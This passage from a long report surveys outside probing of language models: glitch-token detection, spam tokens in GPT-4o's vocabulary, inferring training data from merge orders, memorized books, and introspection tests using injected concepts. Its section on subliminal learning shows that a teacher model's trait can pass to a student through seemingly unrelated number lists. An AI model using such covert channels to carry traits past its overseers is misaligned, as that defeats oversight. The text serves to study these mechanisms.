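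Tests on 24 models typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates as under-trained. These made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, or 50 to 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000.

A check that covers only 2% of the tokens could miss many others, so Land and Bartolo also prompted OLMo with all 49,575 of its tokens, and 191 failed. The indicator's 993 top candidates included 175 of these. The other 16, about 8%, were among the lower-ranked tokens, of which only one in 3,000 failed. This is good evidence for the ranking, though it comes from a single model, and the test measures only whether a model can repeat a token.

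Some tokens can't go through the check. Computers store most characters outside the basic Latin alphabet as two to four bytes, and some tokens hold only part of a character, often a single byte that the tokenizer keeps for characters with no token of their own. Nobody can type such a token into a prompt. Other tokens are *unreachable*, meaning that no text makes the tokenizer produce them, usually because of a mistake in its configuration. Land and Bartolo detect these by converting a token to text, tokenizing the text again and seeing whether the same token comes back. They list both kinds separately.

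The tokens they could prompt included many leftovers from merging, as well as control markers that developers had added to the vocabulary by hand.

### Clustering again, and searching for uncertainty

For *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. The models used three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total, and the team labelled 7,895 of these as glitch tokens. They noticed that glitch tokens sit close together in the embedding matrix, as Rumbelow and Watkins had seen in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and built GlitchHunter, a tool that uses this clustering to find them.

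GlitchHunter links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and uses a standard algorithm to split the resulting network into clusters. It then tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster and discards any cluster where none of the tested tokens fails. It repeats this process on the remaining tokens until no more are removed. The method needs E_in, so the team could use it only on open models. On eight of these, they report that 99.4% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens and that it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens.

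The second figure may be unreliable. As a baseline, the team also picked half of the vocabulary at random, which should catch about half of the glitch tokens, but they report that it caught only 39%.

Their definition is also very broad. A token counts as a glitch if a model fails any one of the three tasks, and language models often miscount letters in words they know well. By this definition, more than 2% of the tokens in three ordinary collections of chat data are glitch tokens. Tokens nearly absent from training text are unlikely to be that common in everyday writing, so many of the 7,895 are probably not under-trained.

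Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, dropped the assumption that glitch tokens have a recognizable kind of row. They look for tokens that leave the model unsure what to say next when it has to repeat them, and measure this with *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In the four-token example about France, the entropy is 0.56, and it would reach its maximum of 1.39 if all four tokens were equally likely. Measuring it for every token would require prompting the model with each one, so GlitchMiner uses estimates to choose which tokens to test. It prompts the model with one token, calculates from the weights how the entropy would change if that token's row changed slightly, and uses this to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens. It then prompts the model with the eight that have the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats.

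The team compared the first 1,000 tokens picked by each method on ten models. On average, GlitchMiner's contained 612 glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo's 554 and GlitchHunter's 41. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Land and Bartolo's ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 664 | 568 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 319 |

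On Llama-2-7B, ranking by the weights missed most of the tokens that GlitchMiner found. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues define glitch tokens more loosely. They count any token that the model fails to rank first with all three prompts, so a token with a probability of 30% would qualify if another had 35%. Land and Bartolo would not confirm it, because 30% is far above their threshold of 1%. The extra tokens could therefore be ones that the model has seen but handles badly. They would be useful in a list of strings to avoid, but not for finding out what was missing from the training text.

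*GlitchProber* (2024) trains a classifier on the activations in a model's middle layers, which requires a labelled sample of glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses a few lines of code to break E_out into its main directions of variation and find which groups of tokens dominate them. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of these groups consist of ethically concerning vocabulary. These tokens stand out because they were common in the training text, which is the opposite of under-training.

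### A catalogue made without the weights

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, so an outsider could have run Land and Bartolo's test on it. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, the best-known catalogue of its glitch tokens, describes about a day's work by a hobbyist who did not run that test. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to it on 26 January 2025 and called it "a fun exploration" (Willison, 2025).

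The hobbyist took the vocabulary from the published tokenizer, dropped every entry with unusual characters, and used DeepSeek's API to ask the model to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 tokens, with two slightly different prompts per token. This took about 141,000 requests, but DeepSeek charged very little and set no rate limit.

Many of the failures were fragments left over from longer words. The model repeated "CHANTABILITY", for example, as "MERCHANTABILITY", a word found in software licences. It read " Nameeee", whose origin remained unknown, as an arrow, an emoji or "MR", and when asked who John Nameeee was, it answered about John McCain or John the Baptist. Perhaps a hundred of the failures were words from Cebuano and other Philippine languages. The model associated "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", with temperature, and the hobbyist suspected that this came from descriptions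 of moderate climates in the Cebuano Wikipedia.

Readers soon found gaps in the search. The prompts put each token in quotation marks, and a quotation mark can change how the tokenizer splits the text after it. "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token, but with a quotation mark in front it becomes several ordinary ones, so the search never tested it. The filter had also removed about 57,000 tokens, 45% of the vocabulary, many of them Chinese. They looked like gibberish in the tokenizer's file, but a commenter showed that the tokenizer's decoder turns most of them into normal text.

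Row lengths would have covered the Chinese tokens without depending on quotation marks. They might also have separated tokens like " Nameeee" from leftovers that the model had often seen inside longer words. The hobbyist planned to look at the embeddings next.

### Where the length test fails

The length test relies on weight decay, which developers don't always apply to embeddings. Land and Bartolo name Pythia, GPT-NeoX and the first OLMo as exceptions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo's successor, explains that its developers switched off weight decay for embeddings because the updates to the early layers grow as embeddings shrink, which can make training unstable. Without weight decay, an unused row keeps roughly its random starting length, so whether it stands out depends on how large the developer made the starting values. The output rows of unused tokens still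 drift, so an outsider can use the cosine distance instead, even when the input and output matrices are separate.

The test also can't identify tokens that a model has seen often but handles strangely. Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the unsigned documentation of a software tool, gives an example from two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Among the 2,000 tokens with the shortest rows, 0.3% behaved anomalously in each model. Among 2,000 random tokens, the rates were 0.3% and 0.6%, so row length didn't help find anomalous tokens. This is weak evidence, because 0.3% is only six tokens and the tool applied a strict standard. Both models are also tied, and row length is the wrong indicator for tied models.

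### What the weights save, and what only they show

Prompting a model with every token is affordable. In tests by Li and colleagues, this took about six hours and two million tokens per model on average, compared with 73 minutes and 0.54 million tokens for GlitchHunter. If an API charged one dollar per million tokens, the full search would cost two dollars. Land and Bartolo's method needs far fewer prompts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing only the top-ranked 2% with three wordings each takes 3,000 prompts, compared with 150,000 for the whole vocabulary.

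Ranking the rows takes very little computation and doesn't require downloading the whole model. Liu and colleagues downloaded only the parts of each file that held the embedding tables. For the smallest original LLaMA, E_in would be about 260 megabytes out of some 13 gigabytes. This let them survey 291 repositories, including models that few outsiders could run.

An outsider can find most glitch tokens without the weights if the model has a published tokenizer and a cheap API, as the DeepSeek catalogue shows. The weights make the search faster and help determine whether a token was missing from training. They also reveal tokens that no prompt can contain.

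In some models, near-zero rows cause a fault that prompting would not reveal. Liu and colleagues studied *gated* models, such as Mamba, in which the current token controls how much of the earlier text passes through a layer. A near-zero row almost closes that gate in one layer after another. Further training on text containing the token can then make the calculated change to its row more than 30 orders of magnitude too large. The training software squares that number to measure the overall size of the update, gets infinity, and divides the whole update by it, so every change becomes zero and no error message appears.

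The team lost about 20% of the steps this way when it continued training a Nemotron model on Telugu text. Someone chatting with the model would not notice the fault, because it occurs only during training.

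## What did a public vocabulary and gpt-oss reveal about OpenAI's closed models?

OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT private, so outsiders can't rank the rows of their matrices as Land and Bartolo did with open models. But it publishes their tokenizers, which lets customers work out in advance what a request will cost. In 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, that use the same vocabulary as the closed GPT-5. Outsiders used the vocabulary, and then the open weights, to investigate the closed models and their training text.

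### Spam in the vocabulary of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4's. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, downloaded the vocabulary and listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three of them were phrases that people use in everyday conversation. The rest came from gambling or pornography. The longest, at ten and a half characters, meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". (A token can end partway through a character.)

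Cai didn't need access to the model, but he had to be able to read Chinese. Henry Luo, a researcher in Hong Kong, used software to sort the longest tokens by language. Readers of Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) noticed that his Italian list contained hardly any Italian and that the software had classified "understandably" as German.

The spam may have reached OpenAI through ordinary websites. Advertisers for pornography and gambling insert Chinese text into unrelated sites so that search engines will pick it up. MIT Technology Review cites a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site. The porn site's name appears in at least five GPT-4o tokens. The longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4's older vocabulary are common terms such as "life cycles".

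Cai's list does not show how much of the model's training text was spam, though a Language Log post took it to mean that 90% was. One commenter replied that the text used to build a tokenizer is not the text used to train the model. Another pointed out that spammers repeat long phrases, so a list of the longest tokens will contain a lot of spam even if spam is a small part of the text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, counted polluted tokens more systematically. Twelve native speakers labelled the vocabulary's Chinese tokens, searching Google for the ones they didn't recognize. They classed 773 tokens of more than two characters as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about adult content. The paper gives the polluted share as 46.6% in one place and more than 23% in another. The lower figure probably includes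 two-character tokens, because 912 of the 3,920 tokens in the full labelled set, or 23%, were polluted.

The team then trained a model on these labels and used it to search other vocabularies. In all, the study covered nine vocabularies used by 23 models. GPT-4's had no polluted tokens, DeepSeek-V3's had 17 and that of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had 118. Some of these are false alarms, such as the Chinese for "sexual disease" and "play game" in DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, so the difference between GPT-4o and the others is even larger than in these counts.

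Next, the team checked how OpenAI's models handled the polluted tokens, a test that required only text access. They asked each model to repeat a token and to explain it, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the explanations.

| Model | Ordinary Chinese tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated | Ordinary tokens explained | Polluted tokens explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
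| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| o3-mini | 89.6% | 33.1% | 89.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |

GPT-4-turbo could repeat every phrase because its tokenizer splits them into shorter, ordinary pieces. The newer models receive each phrase as one token and often fail to identify it. OpenAI kept using this vocabulary in new models for a year, and they had the same problem.

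### What the order of the merges gives away

Byte-pair encoding always merges the most common pair next, so the order of the merges reflects how common different pairs were in the tokenizer's training text. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joined a semicolon to a line break. That was the most common pair left after the first 51 merges, so the text must have included a lot of computer code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a method for estimating how much of the text belonged to each language or type. They need sample text for each category, which anyone can download. They apply the tokenizer's merges to the samples one at a time and count the pairs at each step. If $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, and $c_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in a fixed amount of that category's text, then the pair $m$ that the tokenizer merged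 next must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \ \ge\ \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tokenizer's training text is a mixture of prose and code, and $\alpha$ is the share of prose. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in prose and 5 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs twice in prose and 25 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then 30α + 5(1 − α) is at least 2α + 25(1 − α), so prose is at least 42% of the mixture. If a later merge chose a pair that occurs 10 times in prose and 20 times in code over one that occurs 14 times in prose and 6 times in code, then prose is at most 78%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further.

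An outsider's samples never match the real text exactly, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. The method therefore allows violations and looks for the shares that minimize the total violation.

The team tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for a simpler method that counts how many tokens belong to each language. Telling apart five kinds of English-language data, such as books and web pages, was harder, with a typical error of about 1.3 points. These tests were easier than they might have been because the samples came from the same sources as the tokenizers' training text. When the team used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. An outsider studying a commercial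 tokenizer doesn't know the sources, so their situation is probably closer to the Wikipedia test.

The estimates put the training data for OpenAI's tokenizers at 99% English for GPT-2 and 63% code for GPT-3.5. The estimated share of non-English text rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o. Even an error of several percentage points could not explain these changes.

A tokenizer's training data may differ from its model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first LLaMA's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated a 23.1% share for its tokenizer's. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different selection of text. Some of the gap could also be estimation error, since books are hard to separate from other English.

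A developer who wanted to prevent this kind of analysis would have to withhold the list of merges and shuffle the token numbers. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can run without the list and that a vocabulary with no merge order is harder to exploit. But tokens are usually numbered in the order of their creation, and Hayase and colleagues found that anyone can reconstruct the merges from those numbers.

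### From one token's number to a share of web pages

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how common one particular phrase was. They used Zipf's law, an observation that a word's frequency in natural text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. A token's number is a rough guide to its rank, so they trained tokenizers on public collections of text, counted every token, and fitted curves of the form

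$$F(i) = a\, i^{\,b}$$

where $F(i)$ is the frequency of token number $i$, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit, with $b$ negative. One curve runs through the middle of the data and two others enclose nearly all of it.

The team tested whether curves from one collection work on another, using four English or multilingual collections mixed with Chinese web pages. In most cases, over 96% of the polluted tokens fell within the outer curves. For Dolma, only 60% to 69% did with curves from the other three collections. This is a lenient test, because the outer curves are far enough apart to include almost any token. In a stricter test on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%.

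The team then applied the method to GPT-4o. Token 185,946 is the Chinese name of a Japanese adult film actress, and three fragments of the name are also tokens. From the token's number, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text. They also used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to measure how much of a typical page that mentions her consists of her name, and their figures imply about 0.017%. Dividing the first number by the second suggests that pages mentioning her make up 0.5% of the text.

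OpenAI's training text is private, so the team tested the estimate on a substitute. They added pages that mention the actress to the Pile, a public and mostly English training collection, so that those pages made up 0.5% of the text, and trained a new tokenizer on the mixture. Her name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the three fragments also got numbers close to their GPT-4o ones. Noticeably larger or smaller shares of these pages gave clearly different numbers.

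The agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because the two percentages are shares of different things. The team's formula gives a share of the *Chinese* text, whereas the pages in the experiment were 0.5% of the whole mixture. The paper describes the 0.5% in both ways. The difference could be large. Hayase and colleagues list the most common non-English languages in the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer, from French at 2.9% down to Hindi at 1.4%, and Chinese isn't among them. If Chinese made up at most 1.4% of the text, then 0.5% of the Chinese part would be at most 0.007% of the whole, about one-seventieth of the share in the experiment. The experiment does show that a modest amount of spam can create these tokens.

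The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese "hello", token 188,633. The two token numbers are so close that the fitted curve gives almost the same frequency for both. The formula multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.6. So the name takes up more of the text, but it doesn't appear much more often.

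This evidence concerns the text used to train the tokenizer. OpenAI could have filtered out the spam before it trained GPT-4o, leaving the tokens as leftovers like " SolidGoldMagikarp". Sander Land told MIT Technology Review that mismatches between the tokenizer's data and the model's are common because developers usually train the tokenizer early, with less filtering. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the spam stayed in for the main stage of training and was absent from the later stages. They point out that a GPT model given one polluted token tends to produce related ones, which it would have had to see together to learn the connection.

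### Row lengths in gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss gave outsiders a new way to study OpenAI's closed models. The two gpt-oss models have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI described their training text only in general terms, as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. But gpt-oss shares a vocabulary with GPT-5, so row 185,946 of its embedding matrix belongs to the same string as row 185,946 of GPT-5's embedding matrix, which outsiders can't see.

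In September 2025 an independent researcher sorted the rows of E_in in gpt-oss by length, which Land and Bartolo use as an indicator for models with separate matrices. About 936 rows had lengths near 2. Nearly all belonged to special tokens that OpenAI had reserved. A few belonged to single bytes, including some that never occur in valid text.

The researcher attributed the short rows to weight decay. A commenter objected that this assumes OpenAI applied decay to the embeddings and kept the input and output matrices separate. Anyone can check whether the matrices are separate in the downloaded weights, but not whether OpenAI applied decay. The rows' length of 2 is also far above the trillionths that Liu and colleagues measured in OLMoE, so any decay must have been much weaker, or the starting values much larger. The researcher hoped to estimate the number of training steps from the rows'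 average length, which would require knowing the step size, the decay strength and the starting length.

The objection is weaker against the claim that these rows are unused. Some of them belong to bytes that cannot appear in valid text, so those rows show what an unused row looks like in gpt-oss, whatever the cause.

The longest rows for English tokens belonged to words such as " accordingly" (247), " code" (244) and "The" (233). Among tokens in other scripts, the longest belonged to words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, with lengths between about 195 and 214. Under-trained tokens should have short rows, so it was surprising that these Abkhaz and Chinese rows were longer than those of most normal tokens. Nobody has a tested explanation for this. But if the spam had been completely absent from the training text of gpt-oss,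 we would expect its rows to be near 2, like those of the other unused tokens. Their length is evidence that training changed them.

### Testing the phrases on GPT-5

The researcher then asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a word in Malayalam, an Indian language, that apparently means "people". This suggests that GPT-5 had learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it.

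For a broader test, the researcher took the Chinese tokens with the longest rows in gpt-oss and asked GPT-5, its two smaller versions and the two gpt-oss models to translate each token into English and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. Anthropic's Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the 49 tokens in the published results and wrong all four times for 19.

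The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. The argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-5 and gpt-oss share a vocabulary, so GPT-5 receives each of these phrases as a single token.
2. A model that receives a phrase as a single token can translate it only if the token occurred in its training.
3. GPT-5 can translate some of the phrases, so they occurred in its training text.
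4. The phrases are typical of adult websites, so that is where they came from.

Anyone can confirm with the published tokenizer that the vocabulary is shared, but an outsider still has to check that the phrase reaches the model as one token. In the DeepSeek catalogue, adding a quotation mark was enough to split a token into ordinary pieces, which a model could translate without ever having seen the whole token. The analysis included a check with a tokenizer viewer for the phrase it covered in most detail.

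Correct translation is also strong evidence that a token appeared in training. The model has only the token's embedding row to work from, and a row that training never updated contains no information about lotteries or films. Four consecutive correct translations are hard to explain by luck.

A model's failure to recognize a phrase is much weaker evidence about its training data than a success. The researcher inferred that the phrases the models didn't recognize were probably absent from the training text, but the row lengths suggest otherwise, at least for gpt-oss. One lottery phrase had a row of length 208, among the longest of all the Chinese tokens, yet neither gpt-oss model translated it correctly even once. If long rows mean that training changed them, this phrase did occur in the training text, but too rarely or in contexts too uninformative for the models to learn its meaning.

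The weakest part of the argument is where the phrases came from. The researcher noticed that the recognized phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rank correlation between GitHub hits and correct answers was 0.448, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Some of the hits were spam, but others were blocklists, which list phrases for a content filter to reject. A developer who filtered out every porn site would still pick up the phrases from a blocklist.

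The researcher acknowledged that GitHub hits might only reflect how common a phrase is across the web. The phrases could also have come from hacked or hijacked pages. In mC4, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with normal content in the middle and one gambling phrase repeated 67 times around it. An outsider could count each phrase in Common Crawl as well as on GitHub and see which count better predicts GPT-5's answers. Until someone does, the evidence supports the claim that GPT-5's training text included the phrases, but it is unclear whether the text included the sites themselves.

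The open weights also contributed less to this result than one might expect. Cai's list and the published vocabulary already supplied many similar phrases, and Zhang and colleagues had tested hundreds of them on closed models without using any weights. The researcher didn't compare the phrases that had the longest rows with a random sample of spam tokens, so it isn't clear that row length helped identify phrases that GPT-5 would know.

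### When is an open model evidence about a closed one?

If two models share a tokenizer, an outsider can take a list of suspect tokens from one and test them on the other. This worked from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and it works from gpt-oss to GPT-5. The same tokens won't necessarily cause anomalies in both models, because one developer can borrow another's vocabulary and train on different text. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by taking the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's and adding 27,744 of its own. Most of Llama 3's vocabulary therefore reflects text that OpenAI chose, and a string that was common in that text may be rare in Meta's training data.

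A shared tokenizer can be enough to study the text that the tokenizer was trained on. Google's open Gemma models use a subset of the vocabulary of its closed Gemini models. Hayase and colleagues think Google probably truncated Gemini's vocabulary to make Gemma's. If so, the merges are in the same order, and the researchers' estimate that 28% of the text behind Gemma's tokenizer was non-English also holds for Gemini's.

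To use an open model to infer what a closed model saw in training, an outsider needs reason to think that the two shared training text. For gpt-oss and GPT-5, the phrase test offers some evidence. The larger gpt-oss model translated 16 of the 49 phrases correctly at least twice, and GPT-5 did the same for 14 of those 16, but for only 14 of the other 33. So GPT-5 probably knows a phrase that gpt-oss knows, but may or may not know one that gpt-oss fails on. The overlap doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same data for both, since two models trained on separate copies of the web would both learn the most common phrases.

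Two models can also be alike because one learned from the other, or both learned from a third. Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model, the *teacher*. A teacher that can't produce a token will never include it in that text, so its students would see the token less often, even if they shared no web pages with the teacher. The same gap in two models could then come from the teacher rather than from shared web pages. Row lengths can't distinguish these explanations, but a developer's account of its training could.

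An outsider can check a behaviour directly in a closed model that is still available, as the researcher did with GPT-5, but cannot do the same for a claim about the model's internals. GPT-5 very likely also has unused rows for bytes that never occur in valid text. Only OpenAI can check whether its rows for the gambling phrases are unusually long, as they are in gpt-oss.

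## What do log-probabilities show that sampled text hides?

In the test of GPT-5 on spam phrases, each model got four attempts per phrase. Four attempts are enough to distinguish a phrase the model nearly always translates correctly from one it usually gets wrong, but not one it rarely gets right from one it never does. If a model gets a phrase right once in a hundred attempts, four attempts will contain no correct answer 96% of the time. With log-probabilities, an outsider can read a small probability directly instead of sampling until the rare answer appears.

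### How many samples a rare token takes

If a token has probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an outsider needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

It is hard to judge how common a token is from one appearance. Estimating its probability $p$ to within about 10% takes around 100 appearances, or about $100/p$ samples.

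| Probability | Logprob | Samples to see the token once | Samples to estimate its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also find that detecting a 1% event takes 300 samples and that reliably estimating a 0.1% event takes about 100,000.

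Suppose an update to a model raises the probability of some token from 0.0001 to 0.001. A service that answers ten million such requests a day would then produce the token about 10,000 times a day instead of 1,000. An outsider who takes 100 samples before the update and 100 after it has about a 90% chance of never seeing the token. With log-probabilities, the outsider could see the token's logprob rise from −9.21 to −6.91 by making one request before the update and one after, if the token is on the returned list.

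Sampling is affordable for a single prompt. OpenAI's chat API can return 128 answers per request, so 30,000 one-token answers take about 235 requests. The cost becomes a problem when an outsider has thousands of prompts to test.

### Memorized books

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Long passages are therefore very unlikely unless the model has memorized them. Even if every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the model will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 samples.

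In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used log-probabilities to measure how much 14 models had memorized of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta had used to train its Llama models. They took 100 tokens of a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%.

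Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and those with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 0.4% of the book. An average over all of Books3 would have hidden this difference, since the model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages.

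The team ran the models on its own hardware and computed each probability in one pass over the text, without generating anything. *The Great Gatsby* alone has about 27,000 overlapping passages. Detecting each one at the 0.1% threshold by sampling would take 3,000 attempts, or 81 million 50-token continuations for the whole book. All the experiments together took 394 GPU days, which is a lot for an independent researcher.

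Sampling would have been enough for the most heavily memorized books. Starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", the team got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce almost the whole Harry Potter book, using a search that keeps the most likely continuations at each step. But sampling could not have supported the study's controls, which were four books published after Llama was trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage in them reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. An outsider who drew 3,000 samples per passage would have seen no matches, but would probably also have seen none for a passage with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The log-probabilities show that the study's threshold of 1 in 1,000 is far above anything that chance produced.

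Temperature 0 can mislead in the other direction. In one example from the 2026 paper, the smaller LLaMA 13B had a 14% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word. A test at temperature 0 would have missed this every time, because the most likely continuation was slightly different.

### A " yes" behind the "no"

Anthropic had reported that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models could sometimes detect when researchers inserted a concept into their activations. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Theia Vogel (2025), then an independent researcher, tested whether the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could do the same. Vogel made a vector for "cat" and added it to the activations in the model's middle layers while it processed an opening message and a preset reply. Vogel then removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and prefilled the answer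 with "The answer is".

The sampled answer was no, but injecting "cat" raised the probability of " yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. Injecting "bread" raised it only to 0.193%. Vogel then added text to the prompt explaining how a language model could in principle detect such injections. With this prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of " yes" from 0.757% to 53%.

The injection might make the model say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that this yes-or-no test is unreliable in small models because the steering itself biases the answer. Vogel had checked for this by asking questions whose answer is always no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. On those questions, the "cat" injection raised the probability of " yes" only from 0.001% to 0.005%.

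A change in percentage points is hard to interpret when the starting points differ. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, which Vogel published under the name vgel, suggested a comparison that doesn't depend on the starting percentage. The *odds*, the probability of " yes" divided by that of " no", allow one:

| Prompt | " yes" without injection | " yes" with "cat" injected | Odds multiplied by about |
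|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| With the explanation | 0.757% | 53.125% | 150 |
| With the explanation, but the wrong location for the injection | 3.296% | 22.266% | 8 |
| With meaningless filler text of the same length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 220 |

Vogel took the filler result, 4% against 53%, as a sign that the explanation mattered and not only the prompt's length. The odds suggest otherwise, because the injection had at least as large an effect with the filler, and the explanation mainly raised the starting point. A longer prompt also gives the injection more positions to act on, which could account for much of the effect. But length can't explain why naming the wrong location weakened the effect so much, so the prompt's wording does seem to matter. On the control questions, the odds rose about fivefold, far less than 150-fold.

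The software behind Vogel's results apparently rounded each logit to the nearest eighth. The percentages for " no" and " yes" add up to more than 100%, and they match gaps between the two logits of −6.5, −6.25 and −5.25, all multiples of an eighth. Each effect compares four rounded logits, so rounding alone could shift it by up to a quarter. The "bread" effect with the short prompt is exactly a quarter, so it might come entirely from rounding. The "cat" effect is 1.25, too large for rounding to explain.

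Repeated sampling could have replaced the logprobs here, but showing the difference between 0.150% and 0.522% would take around 4,000 answers with the injection and 4,000 without. For "bread" it would take about 150,000 of each. With the improved prompt, a few dozen answers would be enough. The logprobs were most useful for noticing the effect, since someone who saw only the model's "no" would have had little reason to improve the prompt. Vogel needed the weights anyway to inject the concept.

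Vogel later joined a research group that ran a larger version of the test. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report that accurate information in the prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of detecting injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. This is stronger evidence than Vogel's comparison, because a prompt that only made the model more likely to say yes would have raised both rates.

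### Owls and numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In the best-known example, researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues looked for an explanation in the logits of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand numbers in its last internal vector, so the rows of the unembedding matrix can't all point in independent directions. Whatever raises the logit of "owl" will also raise the logits of some unrelated tokens, which Zur and colleagues call *entangled*.

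To find numbers linked to an animal, researchers told a model that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability as an answer. One such number was "087", which the model would almost never produce in reply to that question. They then told the model that it loved the number 087, and "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being among the five most likely answers. Telling it that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning.

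Sampling could hardly have produced the list of suspect numbers. If "087" had a probability of one in 100,000, an outsider would need about 300,000 answers to be fairly sure of seeing it once, and many more to rank it against other numbers. Someone with only text access could still have worked backwards by telling the model that it loved a number, asking ten times for its favourite animal, and repeating this for every number from 0 to 999. Those 10,000 requests would easily have caught a pair like 23 and "cat", although it was the logits that gave the researchers a reason to try such prompts.

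It is less certain that entangled tokens cause subliminal learning. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the team kept the teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens explain only part of the effect. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the effect doesn't need entanglement and depends instead on a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

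### Recovering a hidden prompt

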